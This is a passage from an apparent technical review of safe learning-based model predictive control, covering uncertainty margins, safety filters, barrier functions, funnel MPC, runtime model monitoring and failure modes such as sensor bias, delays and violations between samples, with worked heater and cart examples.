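Growing the ellipsoid step by step can overstate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the unknown function as if it could change at every step. Suppose a cart's motor may be up to 20 per cent weaker or stronger than its model assumes. The plan accelerates the cart from rest at 1 metre per second squared for one second, then brakes equally hard for one second. The cart ends at rest whatever the motor's true strength, because the error changes the acceleration and the braking by the same factor. A calculation that lets the strength differ between the two seconds gives a final velocity anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4 metres per second.

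Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, avoid this by drawing complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each function is one possible version of the plant and stays the same over the whole horizon. The controller looks for one input sequence that satisfies the limits for every sample.

One study compared three ways of predicting the uncertainty in a simulated pendulum's motion over 31 steps, using 200,000 sampled models as the reference. An older method, which treats the errors at successive steps as independent, gave regions that were much too small. A method with growing ellipsoids gave regions that were much too large. The third method used only 20 samples and gave regions close to the reference.

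In a second simulation, a car overtook other vehicles without violating its constraints. The controller had 60 milliseconds for each step. With 20 samples and one round of optimisation per step, the calculation took 32 milliseconds on average using a graphics card. The overtaking run used two rounds, which took 64 milliseconds, slightly too long for a real car at that rate. With 80 samples, one round took 111 milliseconds.

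Twenty samples may all miss the true plant, however, so this version has no guarantee. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, calculate how many samples would be enough. If each sample has at least a chance p of lying within a tolerance ε of the true function everywhere, then the number of samples must be at least

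N = ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

With p at one in 1,000 and δ at 0.01, the requirement is about 5,300 samples. As the tolerance ε shrinks, p falls steeply and the required number of samples, N, rises. For a Matérn kernel, a common choice for rougher functions, the logarithm of N grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power d/ν, where d is the number of states and inputs and ν describes the smoothness. If d is twice ν, halving the tolerance could raise the requirement from 1,000 samples to about a trillion. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar count and describes it as a conservative worst-case bound that can be large.

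The controller covers the remaining tolerance ε and the disturbance with an ordinary margin that grows over the horizon. After each measurement, it also discards any sample whose predictions have changed by more than they could if the sample were within the tolerance. The previous plan, shifted forward in time, then remains valid for every sample that is kept, so the problem is recursively feasible. If the problem is solvable at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plant satisfies its limits at every later step.

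Prajapat and colleagues prove this under four assumptions: a known B, a known limit on how fast the plant can increase the distance between two states, a known maximum disturbance, and a terminal set that works for every sample. Their simulated car example uses up to 20 million samples to compute the region the car could reach, a million times as many as the fast controller of 2024 uses.

### Ensembles and Lipschitz bounds

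An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, often on different parts of the data. The spread of their predictions estimates the uncertainty. Ensembles handle large data sets more easily than Gaussian processes do, but a small spread shows only that the networks agree, and they may share the same error if they all learned from the same unrepresentative data. Schoellig and colleagues list ensembles as a way to quantify uncertainty in reinforcement learning, where any safety guarantee comes from an added component such as a safety filter.

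A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly a function can change. If the heater's missing heat can change by at most 0.5 degrees per kilowatt, and an exact measurement at 7 kilowatts gave 1.4 degrees, then the missing heat at 8 kilowatts lies between 0.9 and 1.9 degrees. At 10 kilowatts, it lies between −0.1 and 2.9 degrees. These bounds hold with certainty if the figure of 0.5 is right. An engineer can calculate an upper bound on a neural network's rate of change from its weights, but a bound for the plant has to come from physical knowledge. The steepest slope in the data is only a lower estimate, because the plant's response may be steeper between the recorded points.

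Lipschitz bounds can become very wide over several steps. In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) rejected them for a network that predicts from a window of past measurements, and measured the errors instead. Part of each window is copied into the next, so errors in that part never shrink, and the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

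### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin without assuming anything about the model or the shape of the error distribution. The engineer keeps some data out of training, runs the finished model on them and sorts the absolute errors by size. With m errors and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is the error at rank

q = ⌈(m + 1)·(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For α at 1 per cent and 99 errors, q is 99, so the margin is the largest error. With 999 errors it is the tenth largest. With fewer than 99 errors, q exceeds m, and the method gives no finite margin.

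The proof requires the old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to be the largest, the second largest and so on. Among 100 errors, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, and it can exceed the margin taken from the other 99 only if it is the largest.

A controller can break this assumption because its decisions affect which errors occur. In the extreme case of the old thermostat, the wrong model fitted the month of data perfectly, so it would have received a margin of zero. Held-out errors from ordinary operation would also have been misleading in the simulated houses of Raisch and colleagues. The optimiser adds further bias by favouring plans that look better because of the model's errors.

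An engineer can collect new errors while the controller runs and recalculate the margin. But the new margin changes the controller's decisions, which changes the errors again.

Xu and colleagues tested conformal margins on a simulated apartment building with eight zones, each of which had to stay between 19 and 24°C. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose settings for four thermostats to reduce the electricity bill. To calibrate the margins, they ran the model for several steps with the recorded thermostat settings and noted the largest error among the eight zones at each step. They assumed these errors were exchangeable with those under the new controller, even though it chooses different settings.

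A model trained by itself needed a margin of 1.67 degrees for the first step, which leaves a permitted range of only 20.7 to 22.3°C. Training the model together with a neural network that replaces the solver reduced this margin to 1.15 degrees on average, but the jointly trained models' errors grew faster over the horizon. A margin above 2.5 degrees leaves no permitted temperature. At a horizon of eight steps, only 4 of 80 jointly trained versions had a permitted range at every step, compared with all 16 versions that used the separately trained model.

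The study also calculates a lower bound on the probability that the building satisfies its limits over the next 15 minutes. The researchers take the share of separate test cases in which the first prediction falls within the tightened range, then subtract both an allowance for the limited number of cases and the 1 per cent that the margin may miss. With 1,000 cases and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance would be 4.8 percentage points. The median bound was 81.4 per cent for the jointly trained versions and zero for the others. The bound applies to a single step, so it does not establish that a whole day will pass without a violation.

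### Bands that are too narrow

The proofs for Gaussian processes hold for the calculated β, but experiments often use a smaller one, so they test the controllers without the constant that the guarantees require. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in 2018 because the theoretical value can be conservative, and did so again in 2019. Prajapat and colleagues used 2.5 in their 2024 simulations. If λ is 1, γ is 10 and δ is 0.01, the formula gives 15.8 plus B. If the error is normally distributed, a band with β at 2 contains it about 95 per cent of the time at a single point, and less often at all points at once.

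A wrong choice of functions is harder to notice than a small β. Schoellig and colleagues warn in their overview of methods that Bayesian linear regression becomes overconfident if its basis functions, the shapes it combines, don't match the plant. Suppose the heater's missing heat is really 0.03·u², but the engineer assumes a straight line through zero. After 1,000 measurements at 5 kilowatts with half a degree of noise, the fitted line predicts 1.2 degrees at 8 kilowatts, with a band of ±0.05, but the true value is 1.92. More measurements at 5 kilowatts would narrow the band without reducing the error.

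Gaussian processes can fail in the same way, because their variance formula doesn't contain the measured errors e. With a fixed kernel, the width of the band depends only on where the engineer measured. If the reading at 7 kilowatts had been 5 degrees instead of 1.4, the band would have moved but kept its width. Engineers can refit the kernel after such a reading. Prajapat and colleagues chose their kernel by maximum likelihood from 45 data points. But the proof takes the kernel and B as given.

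Suppose the heater has a booster coil that switches on above 7.5 kilowatts and adds 1.5 degrees per step. After its two measurements, at 5 and 7 kilowatts, the cautious controller still applies 7.8 kilowatts, and the vessel reaches about 81 degrees. A sudden jump has no finite norm under the chosen kernel, so no value of B would be correct. The original heater does not strictly satisfy the assumption either, because the kernel permits no straight line except zero, although it permits curves extremely close to one. The theorem therefore does not explain why the band in the table contained the true values.

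### Do imperfect margins still help?

A margin may prevent violations even if its stated probability is wrong. The apartment building provides a fairly direct test of this, because Xu and colleagues ran each controller with and without the margins for the coldest week of the simulated winter. They chose settings that pushed the temperatures towards their limits. The table gives the violations in degree-hours, which combine size and duration.

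| Controller | Without margins | With margins | Change in electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with an online solver | 15.3 | 0.09 | +2.9% |
| Neural network, separate model | 55.4 | 0 | +25.4% |
| Neural network, joint training | 277.1 | 0 | +24.6% |

The margins nearly eliminated violations in all three cases, so they clearly helped in this building. The remaining violation under MPC is unsurprising because its temperature limits were soft. The stated probabilities predicted the result poorly. For the network with the separate model, the guaranteed probability was at most 0.3 per cent in every version, yet the version tested completed the week without a violation. A low bound may mean only that the predictions often fell outside the tightened range while the real temperatures stayed within the true range.

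The study did not compare its calculated margin with one guessed by an engineer. A fixed margin of 1.5 degrees might have worked equally well, so the test is stronger evidence for using a margin than for calculating it this way. The test also covered only one building for one week and used no hardware. Predictive controllers with Gaussian processes have run on real machines, including race cars and robot arms, but Prajapat and colleagues explain that the standard approach for such controllers relies on approximations that carry no guarantee.

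In 2019, Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with a chance-constrained controller. Both had to move a simulated cart to a target near the end of its rail without letting the pole on top fall over. The table gives the share of failed runs for three planning horizons. SafeMPC planned its route to the target over the same horizon as the other controller, and it also planned a separate two-step return to the safe set.

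| Horizon | Chance-constrained MPC | SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% |

At the longest horizon, SafeMPC also performed nearly as well as the other controller's successful runs, with a cost about 7 per cent higher. Its caution worsened performance much more at the shorter horizons, and at 10 steps its cost was at least four times as high.

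SafeMPC achieved this with β at 2, so the band worked well enough here without the proved constant. But the controllers also differed in other ways. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at five steps to ignoring the long-term effects of an action. At 15 steps, the chance-constrained controller often seemed unable to find a feasible plan and had no backup, whereas SafeMPC could still follow its last safe plan.

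## What can a backup controller add when the model is wrong?

A safety filter can give other controllers a backup like SafeMPC's. It checks each proposed input and changes it only if the input could lead to a constraint violation. The proposed input may come from a learned predictive controller, a neural network or a person with a joystick.

Most filters need a model of their own to detect a dangerous control input. If that model contains the same error as the controller's, the filter will let through the dangerous inputs that the error causes. How much a backup adds therefore depends on what it relies on besides the learned model.

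### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that approves an input only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. With u_L as the proposed input, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to the model equation, the input and output limits at every planned step, and x_N ∈ X_f

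The plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} is a backup plan. It has to end in the terminal set X_f, where a simple controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The filter measures the state and receives the proposed input.
2. It searches for an N-step backup plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. If a backup plan can start with the proposal itself, the filter passes the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the first input of the closest plan.
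4. If no N-step plan exists, the filter searches for a plan that is one step shorter, and shortens it again after each further failure. With an exact model, the rest of the last certified plan always solves this shorter problem.
5. If the search for a full-length plan fails N times in a row, the plant has reached the terminal set, and the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the cart on its one-metre track is at 0.7 metres and moving at 0.7 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. A neural network outputs full acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds. The cart would then be at 0.775 metres and moving at 0.8 metres per second, so it would need 0.32 metres to stop and have only 0.225. Coasting would also take it past the end. The filter instead applies the closest safe input, which is braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared. In the next cycle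 the cart needs all the remaining track to stop, so the filter brakes fully whatever the network outputs.

The filter's objective contains no target or energy term, so it works without knowing the task. It can also plan over a shorter horizon than the main controller. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car, where checking that it can still brake to a low speed takes a much shorter horizon than planning a comfortable drive.

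### The theorem and its error bound

Suppose the cart can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the filter's model uses 1.25. In the same situation, the filter allows the cart to accelerate at 0.54 metres per second squared. The filter applies full braking from the next cycle onwards, but the cart still stops almost 6 centimetres past the end of the track.

To allow for such errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on the backup plan. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

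- The designer knows a terminal set and a controller that keeps the plant safe within it.
- Near every planned trajectory, some feedback rule would shrink deviations from the plan at a known rate. The filter never has to use this rule.
- The learned model comes with an error set for every state and input. With probability at least p, these sets contain the true error at every step, and they change only gradually between neighbouring states and inputs.

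The filter tightens the limit at planned step i by the fraction ε·(1 + √ρ + … + √ρ^(i−1)), where ρ < 1 describes how well feedback shrinks deviations. The theorem states that for every ε above zero there is an error size ê such that the plant satisfies all its limits at all times with probability at least p, provided that the first problem has a solution and the filter accepts only plans along which the error sets stay suitably within ê.

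The theorem doesn't give the value of ê. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by simulation, which is how they chose the tightening for their own example. In that example, a weak motor had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With ρ at 0.99, ε at 0.02 and a 20-step plan, the limit of 185 degrees shrank to about 114 at the plan's last step. The pendulum could still reach the top because only the backup plans had to obey these stricter limits, and they led back to the hanging position. The learner mastered the swing-up in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, without a violation. It broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

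The filter by Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues also handles unbounded noise, but its guarantee applies to each step separately. It still needs a set that contains the model error with a stated probability.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. The plant may still violate a limit before it recovers.

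### Filters on real machines

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tested a filter on a 1:28-scale car. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. When a human driver deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the wall, it kept the car on the track throughout. A neural network then learned to drive by imitating an expert controller. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of training but made almost no major corrections by the fifth.

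These results are better than the theory guarantees. The filter had no margin for model error, and its track limits and terminal set were soft constraints. The proof for the terminal set also covers only stretches of track with constant curvature, not the points where the curvature changes.

Filters that intervene only at the last moment can be abrupt, as the cart's sudden full braking showed. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how much of the remaining room each step may use up. For the cart, the room left after full braking is h = 1 − p − v²/2, with p as the position and v as the speed. The filter then requires

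h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(k)

If γ were one half, the filter would brake the cart at 0.59 m/s² in the first cycle instead of 0.2 m/s². *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines this rule with precomputed safe sets to make the intervention adjustable.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned barrier function on a drive-by-wire vehicle while a person tried to race it around an oval. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees, and the vehicle stayed within the road edges. On straights, the filter mostly left the driver's commands unchanged.

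In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor received a constant command to fly at 1 metre per second through a cluttered hallway. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. The barrier function fell slightly below zero a few times, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. These violations crossed only the filter's stricter internal boundary, and the original constraints held throughout the flight.

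A controller that does not account for its safety filter may keep steering towards a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the machine oscillate. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) reduces this oscillation by minimising the next several corrections together. The paper tests the filter on a Crazyflie drone that had to stay within 0.75 metres of the centre while its controller tried to follow a path that reached 1.5 metres. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

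| Corrections minimised together | Steps corrected | Largest correction | Variation in the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 46 cm | 30.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 45 cm | 23.2 |
| 5 | 175 | 42 cm | 13.7 |
| 10 | 194 | 30 cm | 6.2 |

The ten-step filter corrected the drone more than twice as often, but its corrections were smaller and its commands were much smoother. The number of interventions alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter disturbs a controller.

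The same group later trained neural networks with the filter switched on, in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). In simulation, 0.22 per cent of the training steps broke a limit with the filter, compared with 82.8 per cent without it. They attribute the remaining violations to soft limits. But some networks came to depend on the filter. One scored 214 out of 250 with it and 31 when the researchers removed it.

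For flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound on the model error at 0.052, although the largest error they had measured was 0.127. They used the average plus three standard deviations because the measurements contained many outliers. The theorem behind the filter requires a bound that no error exceeds, so it did not apply to those flights.

A filter can also disrupt the learning of the controller it corrects. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an adaptive controller that counteracts the filter's corrections as if they were errors. Its parameters grow to their permitted maximum, which can make the aircraft less stable. The remedy is to subtract the filter's effect from the error before the controller learns from it.

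### Funnel MPC

Robust funnel MPC adds a controller that uses no model. The engineer chooses a reference for the output and a largest permitted error ψ, which may change over time. The permitted errors form a funnel when plotted against time. For the heater, a reference of 78 degrees and a ψ of 2 would keep the vessel below 80, so the funnel can serve as an output limit.

The predictive part minimises a cost that becomes infinite at the funnel's edge:

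e² / (ψ² − e²) + λ·u²

Here e is the predicted error. If ψ is 2 degrees, the first term is 0.33 when the error is 1 degree and 9.3 when it is 1.9 degrees.

*Safe continual learning in model predictive control with prescribed bounds* (Lanza, Dennstädt and colleagues) uses a second controller that compares the measured output with the predicted one and adds a correction to the planned input. The correction is zero while the difference stays below a threshold, but it can become very large when the difference is large compared with the funnel. A third component keeps improving the model from the measurements. Because the second controller handles the model's errors, learning can begin with almost no model.

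Instead of an error bound, the guarantee requires the plant to have a certain structure:

- It has as many inputs as outputs.
- The inputs act directly on the outputs' rates of change.
- The inputs act in a known direction. (Formally, the symmetric part of the gain matrix is positive definite.)
- Any internal states stay bounded as long as the outputs stay in the funnel.

The heater has this structure, since more power always makes the temperature rise faster. The cart doesn't if its output is position, because a force affects the position only by changing the speed. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) extends the method to such plants.

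The guarantee also needs a strong enough actuator. Lanza and colleagues accept a learned model only if

G·(P + largest |dψ/dt| + largest |dy_ref/dt|) ≤ ū

G is large when the input has little effect, P is the fastest rate at which the output can drift by itself, y_ref is the reference, and ū is the largest planned input. For the heater with a constant reference and funnel, the condition requires ū to be at least the power that holds the vessel at 80 degrees, which is 8 kilowatts in the learned model.

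This condition tests only the model, and the real plant may need more control input. Lanza and colleagues warn that the model-free correction can be large and change rapidly, because the controller that produces it cannot plan ahead. Dennstädt explains that the correction is bounded, but that the bound cannot be calculated without knowing the plant. If the vessel came close to 80 degrees, the correction might call for negative power, which a heater cannot deliver. *On Model Predictive Funnel Control with Equilibrium Endpoint Constraints* (2025), which presents a related design, leaves input constraints to future work.

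The evidence for the combined method comes from simulations. In one by Dennstädt, a predictive controller with a wrong linear model let the error leave the funnel, and the model-free controller compensated for this. He also cites simulations in which funnel MPC needed smaller inputs and tolerated slower sampling than a funnel controller without a model.

### A second plan or a limited command

Contingency MPC computes two plans at once, one using the learned model to optimize performance and the other using a fixed model with safety margins. The two plans must share only their first input, whereas Aswani and colleagues required the same inputs for both models over the whole horizon.

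Suppose the cart is at 0.6 metres and moving at 0.7 metres per second. The learned model predicts that the cart can brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, but the cautious plan assumes only 0.9. The learned plan could start with full acceleration, but the cart could then no longer stop in time under the cautious assumption. Because both plans must share the first input, that input is limited to an acceleration of about 0.67. The rest of the learned plan can still rely on the stronger braking, because the controller recomputes both plans before applying the next input.

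*A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning* (Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining a learned-model controller with a cautious one keeps the cautious controller's recursive feasibility. A wrong learned model can then make the plant perform poorly but cannot make it break a limit, provided the disturbance stays inside the set that the cautious plan assumes. In a simulated lane merge, the combination performed better than the cautious controller alone. It also avoids the sudden changes that switching between a main controller and a backup can cause.

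A command governor lets a simple feedback loop control the actuator and limits the target that another controller can give that loop. Suppose the heater's loop applies u = 0.5·r − 0.4·y, where r is the target, and a learned controller sets a target of 85 degrees. At 70 degrees, even a target of 80 would require 12 kilowatts, so the governor lowers the target to 76. After one step the vessel is at 75 degrees, and the governor can raise the target to 80. But the governor calculated these targets with the learned b of 1.0. Because the true b is 1.2, the vessel eventually settles at 82.8 degrees.

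*A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a backup controller to protect a plant from errors in a neural network that imitates a predictive controller. The governor chooses the input closest to the network's proposal that still lets the backup, a simple feedback loop, satisfy the limits forever. In a two-state example, 50 steps took 1.20 seconds to compute, compared with 8.53 seconds for ordinary MPC with a ten-step horizon, although the governor worked from a smaller set of starting states. The paper's proof covers any error in the network but assumes an exact linear model of the plant.

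### Monitoring the model while it runs

A controller can check its model by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. With the replacement heating element whose b was 1.4, the controller would predict 78 degrees but measure 81.1. That error of 3.1 degrees is larger than the assumed bound of 2 degrees, so the bound must be false. If the controller then doubles its margin to 4 degrees, the vessel drops to 77.2 at the next step and settles at 78.2.

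The monitor detected the error only after the vessel had passed its limit. It would have worked better during a cold start. At 50 degrees and full power, the model predicts 55 degrees and the vessel reaches 59, so the monitor could widen the margin long before the vessel nears its limit. With the cart, a monitor cannot detect an error in the modeled braking strength until the cart brakes.

The threshold is also hard to choose. If Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had used their error bound of 0.052 as the threshold, the outliers in their measurements would have triggered alarms. A threshold above the largest recorded error would have avoided those alarms but missed smaller, lasting changes.

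The controller can fall back to a simpler model instead of widening a margin. Qin and Badgwell describe an early industrial example, Aspen Target, which added a neural network to a linear model. The output of this type of network becomes flat outside the range of its training data, so the network would predict that further changes in an input have no effect. The software therefore calculated a model confidence index while it ran. When the index indicated that the network was unreliable, the software gradually turned it off and relied on the linear model alone.

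Fading the network out avoids a sudden jump in the predictions, but the linear model may also be wrong at the new operating point. The index shows only that the network's prediction is doubtful, so an engineer still has to test the linear model there and choose margins for it.

A fallback can also replace the whole controller. Tearle and colleagues trace this idea to the 1998 Simplex architecture, which switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one when the experimental software fails.

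### Enough time and enough force

A backup can help only if it finishes its calculation in time and the actuator is still strong enough to prevent the violation. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* lists as its first requirement that a filter's computing time be bounded and fit within the sampling period. Tearle and colleagues had 12.5 milliseconds per step. Smoother filtering takes longer, and in simulation the ten-step version of the drone's filter needed about 60 per cent more computing time than the one-step version.

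One solution is to keep the slow calculation out of the fast control loop. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot whose filter chooses where the feet land, while a separate learned controller, running 50 times a second, moves the legs towards those points. The robot stayed stable even when the filter was slow, and it completed all its runs among obstacles. However, a stable robot may still step on an obstacle if the new foothold arrives too late. The filter can react faster with a shorter horizon, but it then intervenes more aggressively.

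More computing power cannot make up for a weak actuator. A filter has to intervene while the plant is still recoverable, so its designer needs a cautious estimate of the actuator's strength, preferably from physical tests. A weaker actuator forces the filter to intervene earlier, which leaves the learned controller less freedom.

These designs all act through the plant's actuators, so they cannot turn off a heater whose switch has welded shut; that requires an independent interlock.

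## What can break the guarantee even when the model is right?

Suppose the heater's controller has the exact model, with b at 1.2. The vessel can still exceed 80 degrees if the thermometer is wrong, the solver finishes late, or somebody tampers with the readings. It can also be damaged in a way that no listed limit covers. Proofs of constraint satisfaction usually rule out these cases by assumption, for example that the controller measures the whole state exactly.

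### A thermometer that reads low

Suppose the thermometer reads 3 degrees low. With m as the reading, the controller applies the power for which 0.9·m + 1.2·u = 80. The vessel is really at m + 3, so its next temperature is

0.9·(m + 3) + 1.2·u = 80 + 2.7 = 82.7

The thermometer then reads 79.7, and every constraint in the optimisation problem holds. With bias correction, which removes the lasting effect of a model error, the controller adds power until the thermometer reads exactly 80. The vessel is then at 83, because the correction passes on the full sensor error.

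*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a device that makes hydrogen by splitting water. If the control law ignores a fault in the current sensor, the measured current reaches its target but the true current does not.

The readings alone may not reveal the fault. The faulty thermometer's readings follow m(k+1) = 0.9·m(k) + 1.2·u(k) − 0.3. An accurate thermometer would give the same readings if a steady draught removed 0.3 degrees per step. The vessel is at 82.7 degrees in the first case and 79.7 in the second, and distinguishing the two cases requires information beyond the readings and commands, such as the reading of a second thermometer.

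A slow drift is also harder to detect than a sudden fault. If the thermometer reading drops by 3 degrees in one step, it falls 3 degrees below its prediction. If it drifts by 0.01 degrees per step, the gap between reading and prediction is only about 0.3 degrees when the error reaches 3 degrees, because each prediction starts from a reading that is almost equally wrong. An alarm with a threshold of 1 degree would not go off until the error was almost 10 degrees and the vessel was near 89 degrees.

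A margin can cover measurement error if the engineer knows the largest possible error. For a thermometer that is accurate to half a degree, the heater's controller needs a margin of 0.45 degrees. *Efficient MPC for LC-Filtered Three-Level NPC Inverters in Vehicle-to-Load Applications* (2026) points out that such errors do not accumulate from cycle to cycle if every prediction starts from a fresh measurement. The paper did not test sensor failure.

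Many controllers have to estimate part of the state from other measurements. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an error in the estimated speed can make a controller underestimate the stopping distance. If the cart's estimated speed is 10 per cent below its real speed, its real stopping distance is 23 per cent longer than calculated. This error is almost as large as the one from overrating its brakes.

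Better estimators help, but they can take time to become accurate. In *Moving Horizon Estimation and Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), an estimator that accounted for disturbances cut the drift of a balancing robot with wheeled legs from 121 to 10 centimetres in wind. After 12 seconds, however, its estimate of the gyroscope's constant error had reached only about half the true value of 0.04 radians per second. If the robot relied on the gyroscope alone, the uncorrected half would add more than a degree of error to the estimated tilt every second.

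### Quantities without a sensor

A controller can limit only the quantities that appear in its optimisation problem. If the heating element is at the bottom of the vessel and the thermometer is at the top, the liquid near the element may be at 95 degrees while the thermometer shows 80. The engineer could add the temperature at the bottom to the model, but no measurement would correct that prediction.

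A missing measurement contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank. That level was high while the core was losing water through a stuck valve, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

The impact wrench with the Gaussian-process model has a milder version of this problem. Its hammer strikes an anvil up to 40 times a second, and the target for each blow depends on how far the anvil turned at the last one. According to *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, measuring that angle would require another sensor, so the software estimates it. If the software detects a blow late, the target is out of date and the optimiser may choose a wrong plan. So when the predicted blow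 is less than 2 milliseconds away, the controller applies an average of its recent commands instead.

### Between two samples

A moving mass can cross a limit and come back between two checks, even if both readings are within it. The heater's temperature cannot do this, because it moves in only one direction while the power is constant.

Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, study a mass whose position, speed and acceleration must each stay between −10 and 10. Suppose it is at position 9 with a speed of 6, and the controller applies a constant acceleration of −8 for one step of 1.5 seconds. At the end of the step,

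position = 9 + 6 × 1.5 − 4 × 1.5² = 9

speed = 6 − 8 × 1.5 = −6

Both values are permitted, but halfway through the step the position is 9 + 6 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.75² = 11.25. The mass spends 1.1 of the 1.5 seconds beyond its limit, although the model is exact and every checked value is allowed. Even under full braking, the mass would reach 10.8, so the controller should have kept it out of this state.

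A controller that checked the position every half second would have treated the state as unsafe, since the mass would be at 10.75 at the first check even under full braking. This is why the invariant set calculated in the study is larger for steps of 1.5 seconds than for steps of 0.5 seconds, although the faster controller can react more often. The extra states only appear safe because the slower controller doesn't check the position while the mass is out of bounds.

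Schutz and colleagues instead calculate the set of states from which a constant input satisfies the limits at every finer time step until the next update. This set is smaller when updates are further apart, so a controller can switch to faster updates at any time but must return to the smaller set before slowing down. They also add an allowance for model and discretisation errors to cover the moments between the finer steps.

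Another remedy is to add up the violation over time. The planner tracks an extra quantity q that grows whenever the position p is beyond the limit:

dq/dt = max(0, p − 10)³

If q is the same at the end of a step as at the start, the mass stayed within its limit throughout. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) uses this cubic form and penalises any growth in q. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) allows a small numerical tolerance and calculates the largest violation possible within it, so the engineer knows how much margin to add.

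*Sampled-data optimal control of linear fractional-order systems* (2026) gives a numerical example with a plant whose future depends on its entire past. The state left the permitted set between samples when the controller enforced the limits only at the samples, but stayed inside over the whole horizon when the controller enforced them in continuous time.

### Late and unfinished solutions

A correct command can arrive too late. At 0.8 metres and 0.63 metres per second, the cart has to brake immediately. If the command arrives 0.1 seconds late, the cart coasts for 6 centimetres and stops that far past the end. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) simulated such a delay between a predictive controller and the simpler controller beneath it. The plant broke a state limit that it had satisfied without the delay.

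Measuring only the solver's time can hide missed deadlines. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) describes tests of a motorised pointing mount that was supposed to receive a command every 10 milliseconds. The solver never reported a failure, and in seven trials of the proposed controller it took at most 2.8 milliseconds. Yet 100 of the 12,588 cycles overran, and the longest took 44 milliseconds, because the computer also had to read sensors, run a neural network and send messages.

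An engineer can cap the solver's time, but the solver may then return an unfinished plan. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) tested a cap of 90 milliseconds in 150 driving scenarios. The solver checks the time only between iterations, so it can overrun the cap. Its unfinished plans still kept acceleration, steering and speed within their hard ranges, because this type of solver stays inside simple ranges throughout its search. It generally satisfies the model equation and other nonlinear constraints only once it has converged.

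Those nonlinear constraints can include actuator limits. The robot controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) runs one solver iteration per cycle, and the result can exceed the motors' torque limits. The software therefore clips the torques and recalculates the motion. It then checks the state limits and the distance to obstacles, and reuses the previous plan if a check fails. The usual proof of recursive feasibility also requires the plan to end in the learned safe set, but the software does not check this because enforcing it caused many unnecessary aborts.

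Even a finished solution satisfies the constraints only to within a numerical tolerance. *EIQP* (2025) presents a solver with a proven upper bound on its running time and applies it to a model of a fighter aircraft, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per cycle. The solver met this limit for horizons of up to 20 steps, but with horizons of 15 steps or more the aircraft violated its constraints, because the longer problems were more sensitive to numerical error. A stricter tolerance removed the violations but increased the computation time.

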